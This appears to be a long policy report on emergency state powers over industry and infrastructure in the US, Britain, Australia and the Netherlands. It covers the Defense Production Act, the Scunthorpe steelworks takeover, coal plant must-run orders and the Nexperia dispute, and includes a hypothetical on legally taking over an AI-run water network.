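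The Interior Department followed in early December with an interim rule adapted from the Energy Department's. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that suppliers will have the usual 15 or 10 working days to answer an order, but only two days in certain emergencies. The interior secretary will need the president's approval to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The rule sets out procedures and does not itself direct any company to act.

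### Expiry and renewal

The Act has always had a sunset clause. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Some renewals lasted five or six years, while recent ones have lasted a few months each.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act's powers expired |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap law revived them until 30 January 2026 |
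| December 2025 | The annual defence policy act extended them to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Another stopgap law extended them to 11 December 2026 |

The September extension was one line in a long spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the provision, which replaces the old expiry date with a new one. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. By 5 December there was no report of a further renewal, so most of the Act was due to expire again six days later.

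During the 2025 lapse, companies still had to perform the rated contracts they had already accepted, and the Act still protected them from lawsuits by customers whose orders they had delayed. Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, though they could arguably place new orders under framework contracts that already had a rating.

That advice may be too strict for military goods. Commerce's priority rules also get their authority from the Selective Service Act and related laws, which do not expire with the Defense Production Act. President George H. W. Bush gave Commerce the powers in those laws on 8 January 1991, during an earlier lapse of the Defense Production Act and nine days before the air war against Iraq began. Congress did not renew the act until that August, retroactive to October 1990.

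The sunset clause also exempts voluntary agreements and the review of foreign takeovers. A 1975 law separately preserves the energy power. If Congress missed the December deadline, the president could still use that power to direct supplies to a pipeline or power station, but he would lose the general authority to prioritize a hospital's order for ventilators.

### How H.R. 7688 would narrow Title I

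The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031 and change several of its powers. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

Under current law, the president can use the priority power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also require him to be responding to a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or to a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined to exist.

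These conditions would not be hard to meet in a crisis. The president can declare a national emergency himself, and dozens are already in force. Trump's declaration of an energy emergency in January 2025 could support orders for turbines or pipeline parts. Companies would mainly gain a new argument in court, that an order had little to do with the emergency the president cited.

The conditions could affect routine military orders more. If they applied to the whole priority power, the Air Force might have to connect each rated order for radar sets to a declared emergency. If they applied only to control of the civilian market, hundreds of thousands of orders a year could continue as before. The research service concludes only that the changes could "potentially" narrow the power.

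The bill would at the same time loosen the limits on the Act's financial powers. The government could carry over up to $2 billion in unspent money each year, up from $750 million now, and the largest purchases and subsidies would no longer need an act of Congress. The bill would also set rules for buying shares in companies, and would move many decisions on aid from the president to agency officials and the manager of the Act's fund. It would therefore be easier for a president to pay a factory owner to make more transformers, though it might be harder to order the owner to make them.

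## Britain's Civil Contingencies Act and the 2025 steelworks takeover

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers take almost any kind of property at short notice in an emergency, with or without paying for it. No minister has ever used this power. When the Chinese owner of the country's last working blast furnaces prepared to close them in April 2025, the government instead recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and Parliament passed a new Act the same day.

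### The Emergency Powers Act 1920

Britain's general emergency law began as a response to strikes. The police and railway workers had both stopped work in 1919, and ministers' powers from the First World War no longer suited peacetime. The *Emergency Powers Act 1920* (Legislationline, 1920) allowed the king to proclaim a state of emergency if people interfered with food, water, fuel, light or transport on a scale likely to deprive much of the community of "the essentials of life". Ministers could then make regulations to secure those essentials.

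A proclamation lasted no more than a month, although the king could issue another. The regulations lapsed seven days after ministers laid them before Parliament unless both Houses approved them. If Parliament was not sitting, it had to meet within five days. Herbert Asquith, a former prime minister, complained that ministers could still have a "free run of nearly fourteen days", according to Bennett School's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020).

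The regulations could not impose "industrial conscription" or make it an offence to strike or to peacefully persuade others to strike. The government could therefore take charge of distributing coal during a miners' strike but could not order anyone to dig it.

The Bennett School article counts 12 uses of the Act. A prime minister's written answer from 1984, published in UK Parliament's *emergency powers*, lists the last seven:

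| Workers in dispute | State of emergency |
|---|---|
| Railway workers | 31 May to 21 June 1955 |
| Seamen | 23 May to 5 July 1966 |
| Dockers | 16 July to 4 August 1970 |
| Electricity workers | 12 to 17 December 1970 |
| Coal miners | 9 February to 8 March 1972 |
| Dockers | 3 August to 2 September 1972 |
| Coal miners and power workers | 13 November 1973 to 11 March 1974 |

Five of the seven states of emergency declared in Britain since 1955 began under Edward Heath, prime minister from 1970 to 1974. The regulations for the 1955 rail strike included powers to requisition movable goods and arrest people without a warrant (The Gazette, 1955).

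The *Emergency Powers Act 1964* (Legislationline, 1964) broadened the Emergency Powers Act 1920 by replacing its reference to people's actions with one to "events", so that a flood or an epidemic could also count as an emergency. Governments still used the 1920 Act only for strikes.

By 2004 the government wanted to replace its existing emergency powers law. Baroness Scotland, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that the review behind the new bill had begun after severe flooding in 2000 (UK Parliament, 2004). She called the old definitions of an emergency "poorly focused and out of date". The new law would remove the need for a separate royal proclamation and allow ministers to use emergency powers in one region without imposing them on the whole country.

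### Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare covers only listed harms, including death, illness, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to transport, health services, communications or "a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel". Ministers can add other kinds of disruption to the list only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

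The monarch normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations without one.

Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that the new provision is necessary to deal with some aspect of it, that the need is urgent, and that the regulations are appropriate and proportionate. Ministers call these tests the "triple lock", counting necessity and urgency as one. An existing law does not rule out new regulations if relying on it would risk serious delay or if it might not be effective enough.

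Once they meet those tests, ministers can make regulations that do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do. The regulations can set aside other laws, deploy the armed forces and allow an official to give binding spoken orders. They can also provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)".

In practice, ministers would find it hard to take property without paying. They must declare that the regulations are compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property rights. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a taking without any payment only in exceptional circumstances. An owner could ask a British court to strike down regulations that breached those rights, which the court could not do to an Act of Parliament.

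Regulations made under the Act cannot ban strikes, require military service, change criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. They can punish disobedience with no more than a fine or three months in prison.

The Civil Contingencies Act drops the 1920 Act's ban on industrial conscription, so Baroness Scotland was not quite right when she told the Lords that the bill kept and strengthened the earlier Act's limits. Regulations can now "require a person or body to act in performance of a function", which could arguably include ordering an engineer to run a pumping station. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour, but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. However, the regulations could not forbid the engineer from joining a strike.

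Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of ministers laying them before Parliament. Both periods include the first day, so regulations made on 1 March and laid the next day need approval by the end of 8 March and expire at the end of 30 March even if approved. Ministers can make new regulations, but both Houses must approve those too. Parliament can also amend or cancel regulations at any time, and must return within five days if it is away.

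### Why ministers use other laws

No government has used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act in more than twenty years, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). The Cabinet Office says ministers usually rely on laws for particular sectors, such as energy or water. Parliament has already examined the powers in those laws, and the companies subject to them know what to expect. Britain also has separate powers over computer networks.

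In the pandemic, the obvious occasion to use Part 2, ministers relied instead on a 1984 public health Act and the new Coronavirus Act 2020. The 2020 Act required a report every two months and a Commons debate every six months, a much lighter burden than Part 2's requirement to win votes in both Houses every 30 days. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* says that official guidance reserves Part 2 for catastrophes, such as an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Jeff King, a law professor, told a UK Parliament committee that the 2020 Act also created powers for Scotland and Northern Ireland that would have been hard to create under Part 2.

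These are reasonable explanations, but not using Part 2 also spared ministers some scrutiny. A UK Parliament committee found that most of the pandemic laws, including the most far-reaching, were secondary legislation, often made without Parliament's prior approval. Part 2 regulations also take effect before Parliament votes, but Parliament would have had to vote on them within days.

The official Covid-19 inquiry has recommended that the government review whether Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act could be used early in a crisis, until Parliament passes a more specific law. The Cabinet Office asked for views on this by 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks.

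### The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025

The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in 2020. In late March 2025 it began consulting staff on closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire, where it said it was losing about £700,000 a day. The works supported about 2,700 jobs and was the country's last source of virgin steel, which is made from iron ore instead of scrap (Ingham, 2026, *British Steel nationalised as ministers refuse to let it go bust*).

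Ministers had little time to negotiate. A blast furnace runs day and night on iron ore and coke, a fuel made from coal. If the supply runs out and the furnace cools, the iron inside can solidify, and the owner may never be able to restart the furnace. The government offered to buy raw materials. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the Commons that Jingye had asked for hundreds of millions of pounds instead and was cancelling orders it had already placed.

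The 2004 Act did not fit the problem well. Its list of harms does not include job losses or disruption to steel supplies. The original draft had also covered threats to "economic stability", but ministers removed those words after a parliamentary committee objected. In 2025, ministers might have argued that a ruined furnace was damage to property, but they would still have had to show that it threatened serious damage to human welfare. They would also have needed to make new regulations every month.

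Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* through all its stages that day. The Act, which does not name British Steel, covers any steelmaker whose equipment in England has gone out of use or is at risk of doing so, if the business secretary thinks continued use is in the public interest. The secretary can then issue direction orders to the company and its managers. These can require the company to buy supplies, hire staff, appoint directors, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings.

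If the company disobeys, or if there is a risk that it will, the secretary may also have officials enter the site by force, stop the company from selling equipment, and do anything else the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use. The law treats the officials' actions as the company's own, so if an official orders a cargo of iron ore under the 2025 Act, British Steel is normally the buyer. This reverses the arrangement in the American coal mines in 1943, where the owners' managers became agents of the government.

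The 2025 Act gives the government less direct power over ordinary workers than Labour MP Valerie Vaz suggested when she wrote that it would let the government "direct the workforce" and order raw materials (Vaz, 2025, *Parliament recalled Saturday 12 April 2025*). Direction orders bind only the company and those who manage it. Officials can require anyone on the site to help them, but only once they have grounds to step in. Anyone who then refuses without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for up to two years. Unlike the 2004 Act, the 2025 Act has no exemption for strikers.

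The terms for owners are also harsh by American standards. The government can recover the costs of stepping in from the steel company or others in its corporate group. It may pay compensation but does not have to. The Act has no sunset clause, even though Parliament passed it in a day.

### Scunthorpe on the first day

By Saturday evening the government had both the legal right to enter the works and practical access to it. Workers had reportedly stopped Jingye executives from entering that morning, and the police had gone to the site. The staff wanted to save their jobs, so the government did not have to force its way into the site or its computer systems.

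The government did not need to find anyone who could run a blast furnace, because the crews who had tended the furnaces on Friday did so again on Sunday. An interim chief executive, Allan Bell, took over within days. If the crews had sided with Jingye, officials could have threatened to prosecute them but could not have replaced them before the furnaces cooled.

The weak point was keeping the works supplied. They had only weeks of raw material left, and Jingye had not paid for the next deliveries. In the first few days, the government paid for cargoes waiting at the nearby port of Immingham. It then had to keep buying more from suppliers who needed assurance of payment. Under the Act, the government could require British Steel to order iron ore, but the works also needed ships, credit and public money.

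Officials could easily count the stockpiles and see whether the furnaces were running, and the Act let them demand information from the company. They would have found it harder to tell what Jingye was doing with British Steel's money and contracts outside Britain.

On the first day, the government had access and know-how and could check much of what it needed to, but it had secured continuity for only a short time. It was in a better position than the Energy Department at Craig, where the generating unit was already broken when the order arrived. But the government passed its law just before the supplies ran out. If it had acted a month later, the two furnaces might already have been ruined.

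By the end of 2025 the government had spent more than £200 million on raw materials, wages and other bills to keep the works open. Jingye put the losses at £700,000 a day. At that rate, the works would have lost about £320 million in the 460 days between the Act and nationalisation.

The Department for Business and Trade published its assessment of the Act in January 2026, nine months after Parliament passed it. It justified the powers on the grounds that owners in financial trouble might close major steelworks suddenly and leave Britain permanently unable to make its own steel. This argument supports keeping the furnaces running for a few months more strongly than it supports covering the steelworks' losses indefinitely.

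### From direction to ownership

Jingye remained the legal owner for another fifteen months while the government paid to keep the works running. Parliament responded in July 2026 by passing a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act. It lets ministers transfer a steel company's shares or property to public ownership if they decide it is in the public interest, according to AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* (2026). The government used the power two days after the bill cleared Parliament.

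*UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (Kirka, 2026) reports that an independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation. Jingye argues that the government's intervention caused losses at the works and frightened foreign investors, according to the Associated Press. The company may struggle to prove that it lost much, because a business that loses £700,000 a day may be worth very little to a buyer and Jingye had already planned to close the furnaces. But Jingye could reply that the land and equipment had some value, and that it might have limited its losses if the government had let it close the furnaces in 2025.

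British Steel has belonged to the state since July, although the business department has said that its long-term plans for the industry also need private investment. Eastern Eye's *UK Government to Acquire Speciality Steel UK* (2026) reports that ministers are also moving to acquire a second steelmaker, Speciality Steel UK, after a private deal failed. That company has more than 1,300 jobs. Unlike British Steel, it was already in compulsory liquidation, which a court had ordered in August 2025, and the official receiver, a public official, had taken charge.

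### Could Part 2 hand over an AI-run water network?

Suppose a fictional company, Northmere Water, supplies two million people in northern England. An AI system sets its pumps, valves and chemical doses, and a separate provider runs the model in a data centre near Leeds. Northmere's foreign owner quarrels with the government and tells both companies to switch the system off in three days. Northmere's engineers could run only a third of the treatment works by hand.

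This would very probably count as an emergency. Water is on the list of supplies, the disruption is about to occur, and a long loss of clean water to hundreds of thousands of homes would seriously damage human welfare.

Ministers would then have to explain why existing law was not enough. The Water Industry Act 1991 already lets them give a water company directions to deal with a civil emergency, and a court can put a failing company under a special administrator. Those powers might be enough if the problem lay only with Northmere, but the directions bind the water company and not the firm that supplies its AI. The government could therefore argue that the 1991 Act "might be insufficiently effective", which is all the 2004 Act requires on this point.

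With three days to spare, ministers could probably arrange an Order in Council. The regulations would have to provide for a regional coordinator, and could put that person in charge of the handover. The main powers would come from section 22 of the 2004 Act:

| What the coordinator needs | Words in the Act | What the regulations could require |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, pumps and computers | "requisition or confiscation of property" | Both companies give up possession of the listed equipment |
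| Passwords and manuals | "a power to give directions or orders" | Both companies hand them over within six hours |
| A working AI system | "require a person or body to act in performance of a function" | The provider keeps the model running and its engineers on call |
| A penalty for refusal | "failing to comply with a direction or order" | Anyone who refuses faces up to three months in prison |

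The power to requisition property would be the least useful of these. It would give the coordinator the pumps and the computers, but not necessarily the ability to log in to them. It might not cover the model weights either, because English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. The regulations could avoid that problem by requiring the provider to hand over a copy, since they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can.

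The government could therefore use Part 2 to order the handover. The order would be harder to enforce if the provider kept its computers and staff abroad, where British officials could not enter its buildings or arrest anyone who refused. Three months in prison is also a weaker deterrent than the steel Act's two years, especially for an employee whose foreign employer has told them not to help.

The provider's duty to run the model would end after 30 days unless ministers made new regulations. Northmere's engineers would be unlikely to learn to run the remaining two-thirds of the works by hand in that time. Ministers would probably use Part 2 for the first few weeks while asking Parliament for a water Act modelled on the steel one.

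## Government orders to power grids, computer networks and a chipmaker

Software now makes many of the routine decisions on a large power grid. Every few minutes, a program run by the regional grid operator works out the cheapest mix of power stations that can meet demand and sends each station a target. A government can change the result without altering the program by ordering a station to stay open, so that it remains available to the grid operator. The US Energy Department has done this repeatedly since May 2025 under a 1935 law. Newer laws let governments give orders about the computers themselves, and in Australia officials can also take direct control of them.

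### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The Craig order of December 2025 relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The section applies in wartime, or when the energy secretary decides that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The secretary can then order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. An order that might conflict with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it for as long as he considers it necessary.

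Officials once used this power only in short crises. One compilation lists 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the department let 17 generating units exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

Of the 39 emergencies that the research service lists between 2000 and October 2026, 23 began in or after May 2025. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 71 orders from January to November, counting renewals. Many let a utility run its plants at full power for a few days of extreme weather, at the utility's request. The disputed orders stop owners from closing old power stations. By December 2026 they covered seven stations, six of them coal-fired, and the grid operators do not appear to have requested any of these orders. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026)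 describes a "sharp discontinuity" with earlier presidents' electricity policies and argues that the orders shift authority from the expert federal regulator to the president.

The department has also begun to use equipment that belongs to electricity customers. In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern strained the grid, it let operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the Carolinas call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. Operators could do this only as a last resort, shortly before or during the stage of an emergency when they may have to cut off customers. The department relied on grid operators to pass on the instructions and on data centres to start their own generators. The research service found it unclear how much the generators were used.

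No order since 2000 has required a power station to reduce or stop its output, so the section is untested as a shutdown power.

### What the ordered power stations produced

Utility Dive compared the output of the first six stations with their output in the same months of the previous four years. A station's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce running at full power all the time.

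| Station | Period under orders | Capacity factor | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | June 2025 to March 2026 | 46% | 66% |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | June to December 2025 | 0.5% | About the same |
| R.M. Schahfer, Indiana | January to March 2026 | 17% | 24% |
| F.B. Culley, Indiana | January to March 2026 | 14% | 22% |
| Craig, Colorado | January to April 2026 | Ran for about two weeks in April | Not given |
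| Centralia, Washington | January to April 2026 | Did not run | Not given |

A station with low output may still have been useful, because a reserve plant may justify its cost in a few hours of short supply. Howland's *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* (2026) reports that some of these units did run when electricity was scarce and may have made the grid more reliable. A broken unit provides no reserve, however, and one of the two at Schahfer had a damaged turbine when the first order arrived. Its owner told state regulators that repairs could take six months or more. At Culley, the owner estimated that repairs would cost up to $20.5 million and take 14 weeks, longer than a 90-day order lasts.

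It is also unclear whether the department can require such repairs. A Sierra Club lawyer quoted in St. John's *Trump admin's must-run orders put broken-down coal plants in a bind* argues that section 202(c) covers only decisions about how to operate a plant, not major investments in it, but Schahfer's owner treated compliance as mandatory.

The Department of Energy defends the orders as protection against blackouts. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) notes that Unit 1 at the Stanton station in Orlando generated 66,230 megawatt-hours during a cold week last winter. That shows the unit can be useful, but it was still in ordinary service at the time, and its owner did not plan to idle it until June. The department also expects demand to rise by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with about half of the increase coming from data centres. In its more pessimistic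 projection, supply falls short for 817 hours a year, up from 8.1. However, the department cautioned that grid operators would not let demand grow that far beyond supply, so the projection is better evidence of a need to build than of an emergency in 2025.

The costs are easier to establish. According to Utility Dive, Campbell's operator, Consumers Energy, reported costs of $42 million for the first order and $138 million for the following period to 31 March 2026, after subtracting its income from the electricity market. That is about $590,000 a day over ten months, close to environmental groups' figure of more than $600,000. The company's total had passed $300 million by November, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The Sierra Club estimates a cost of more than $600 million for all the affected stations and expects electricity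 customers to pay it.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling of September 2026

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 11 September 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires immediate action "by DOE in particular". For almost a century, states have decided which power stations to build and close. Michigan's regulators and the grid operator had both approved the plan to replace Campbell, so the department could not use an emergency power to overrule them.

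Pillard relied partly on where section 202(c) appears in the Act. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets a federal commission order a connection if a state or utility asks for one. Section 202(c), which requires no request, comes after both, and she took it to be close to a last resort.

The plant stayed open after the ruling. The court vacated an order from May 2025 that had expired more than a year earlier, and by then a sixth order was in force. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and issued a seventh order on 13 November. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. The department also renewed its orders for the other six stations on or after the day of the ruling.

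Truman gave up the steel mills within hours of losing in 1952. The Energy Department has so far lost only in an appeals court and could still win on rehearing or in the Supreme Court. It also benefits from using short, renewable orders, since a court took about sixteen months to rule on a three-month order and the owner had to keep the plant open throughout. A House bill, H.R. 7977, would limit the department's emergency power to emergencies that exist or will occur within six months. A Senate bill, S. 4337, would allow orders delaying a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked for them.

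### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

In December 2015, Congress added section 215A to the same Act. It covers cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks that threaten equipment essential to the grid's reliability, and it expressly mentions software and data. The president must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then order whatever emergency measures he considers necessary, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". An order lasts no more than 15 days, and each renewal requires a new written decision from the president.

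The orders can go to the owners, operators and users of critical parts of the grid. The secretary can also give their staff temporary access to classified information, since an engineer may need to know how an attack works to stop it. No president is known to have declared such an emergency.

That same month, on 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours by sending crews to substations to close the breakers by hand. After a similar attack, a US energy secretary could order utilities to do the same, but the order would work only if they still had enough people who knew how to operate the breakers manually.

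### The president's wartime power over communications

The president's power over communications is older and more drastic. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), he can close radio stations or let a government department use them if he proclaims a national emergency and considers it necessary for national security or defence. "Radio station" is a broad term in this law and probably covers a mobile phone mast. He can do the same to wire communications only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942.

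The owner is entitled to just compensation. If he rejects the president's figure, the government pays 75 percent of it and he can sue for the rest, much as a railroad could in 1918.

No court has decided how far the section applies to the internet. Senators debated the question in 2010 when they considered a cybersecurity bill that critics said would create an internet "kill switch". The Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services "incidental to" transmitting signals, which would plausibly cover an internet exchange or the station where an undersea cable comes ashore. A data centre that runs an AI model mainly processes information, and transmitting signals is incidental to that work. A judge who read the definition as strictly as the Supreme Court read "regulate" in the tariff case might therefore exclude the data centre.

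Even on a narrow reading, the president could cut such a data centre off by closing the cables that serve it. Customers, including any hospital or power company that depended on the model, would then be unable to reach it. The power to "use or control" a network is much harder to exercise. In 1918 the Postmaster General could rely on the telephone companies' managers to run the exchanges, and a modern president would depend just as much on network engineers.

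### Australia's power to enter company computers

Australia has gone further than the United States or Britain in allowing officials to operate a private company's computers. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers electricity, water, ports, hospitals, banks, communications, data storage and other sectors. Parliament added Part 3A, on serious incidents, in December 2021.

The home affairs minister can use Part 3A only if an incident has affected or is likely to affect a critical asset, and there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, though the minister can give a new one. The government's options become more intrusive in stages:

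| Measure | What it involves | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The company must hand over information about the incident | The information is likely to help the response |
| Action direction | The company must do, or stop doing, something specified | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
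| Intervention request | The Australian Signals Directorate acts on the company's systems itself | An action direction would not be a practical and effective response; the prime minister and defence minister agree |

The Australian Signals Directorate is the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Its staff can analyse computers, install programs, disconnect or remove machines, and copy, change or delete data. The company must help them. If it refuses them entry, police may use reasonable force against property but not against people. Ignoring an action direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

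Suppose ransomware locks the control computers of a Queensland water company. The minister first makes the company hand over its network diagrams and logs. They show that the attackers are still inside, but the company refuses to disconnect a system that also handles its billing, so the minister orders it to. If the only engineer able to do this has resigned, the company cannot comply, and the minister can ask the prime minister and defence minister to agree to send in the Directorate. Its staff might remove the attackers within days, but they would find it much harder to keep the pumps running because they have never worked on that network.

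Technology companies including Microsoft similarly argued, while Parliament was considering the law, that government staff unfamiliar with a complex system could damage it or create new weaknesses. The conditions partly address this concern by having the company's own engineers act first. However, this means that the Directorate intervenes only when the people who know the system best have failed or refused to help.

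The government did not use the intervention power during the large data thefts from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022, or in November 2023, when the ports operator DP World disconnected its systems after an attack and trucks could not collect containers for several days. Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained that the law had been useless after the 2022 attacks because it did little about the consequences once data had been stolen. Parliament responded in 2024 by widening the first two powers to cover those consequences and incidents other than cyberattacks, but it kept the intervention power for cyber incidents only. No use of the intervention power has become public.

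The Act does not cover any part of an asset that is outside Australia. The Directorate could enter a water company's control room in Brisbane, but not a data centre in Oregon that ran the company's AI model.

### British cyber directions

Britain's closest equivalent is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025 and MPs began debating in January 2026. As introduced, it extended existing cyber security rules to companies that manage other firms' IT, most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, and companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electrical load, such as car chargers. A software fault at one company in the last group could switch off as much demand as a city uses.

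The bill lets the technology secretary give directions to regulated companies if a compromised computer system, or one at risk of compromise, threatens national security. A direction must be necessary and proportionate. It could, for example, require a company to increase its monitoring or isolate a risky system. A company that disobeys could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That would deter a large foreign provider more than the maximum of three months in prison under the Civil Contingencies Act.

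As introduced, the bill contained no separate emergency power to shut down an AI model, but an order to isolate a data centre could have much the same effect if the security tests were met. The bill gave officials no power like the Australian one to change a company's systems themselves, so if a company was unable to carry out a direction, fining it would not get the direction carried out. Much of the scheme depends on later regulations, so royal assent alone does not bring all of it into force.

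Ministers already have stronger powers over telecoms. Under the Communications Act 2003, they can order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security. In October 2022 they used a 2021 law to order 35 telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They gave the companies five years because the networks had to keep working while engineers replaced the equipment.

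### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that often cost a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of them. The company is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, but China's Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then sends most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them up and package them as chips.

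On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. The Act allows the government to keep essential goods available in an emergency. Karremans feared that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving Nexperia's technology and production capacity out of Europe. His one-year order barred Nexperia from moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without his approval.

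Separately, Nexperia's European executives asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes within companies, to suspend Zhang, and it did so on 1 October. After a hearing a few days later, the court kept him suspended, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. It had found reason to doubt that Zhang was managing the company properly, including over orders Nexperia had placed with another of his businesses.

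American pressure also played a part. Wingtech was on a US trade blacklist, and court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid similar restrictions. Wingtech called the Dutch action political, while Karremans said he had acted on his own evidence about Nexperia's management.

### Authority that stopped at the border

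China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts. The Dongguan plant then told its staff to follow its own managers and ignore instructions from the Netherlands. The managers were subject to Chinese law, and the workers depended on them for their wages. In late October the head office stopped sending wafers to the plant, saying the plant had not met agreed payment terms.

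Carmakers had small stocks of the chips and could not easily switch suppliers, because they test each part before using it. A shortage of chips worth a few cents each could delay car production. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned that it might have to halt some production.

The Dutch authorities had effective control of Nexperia's offices and European factories, where managers welcomed their help, but almost no control of its plant in Dongguan. The head office had lost the ability to direct or check the work there. It had people who understood packaging but could not send them in, and it told customers that it could no longer vouch for the quality of chips the plant had produced since mid-October.

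China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after signing it, and called this a gesture of goodwill. The company remained divided because the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

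The dispute has since moved to courts in China and the Netherlands. In September 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November Nexperia filed a $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese operations. It alleges that they built a separate supply chain in China and now compete with Nexperia, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies this. A Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property, but Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that it applies only in the European Union.

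On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to stay out of Nexperia's daily business and to withdraw some of its claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) that Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal. Penalties for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech does have assets to lose in the Netherlands, where its shares in Nexperia are held.

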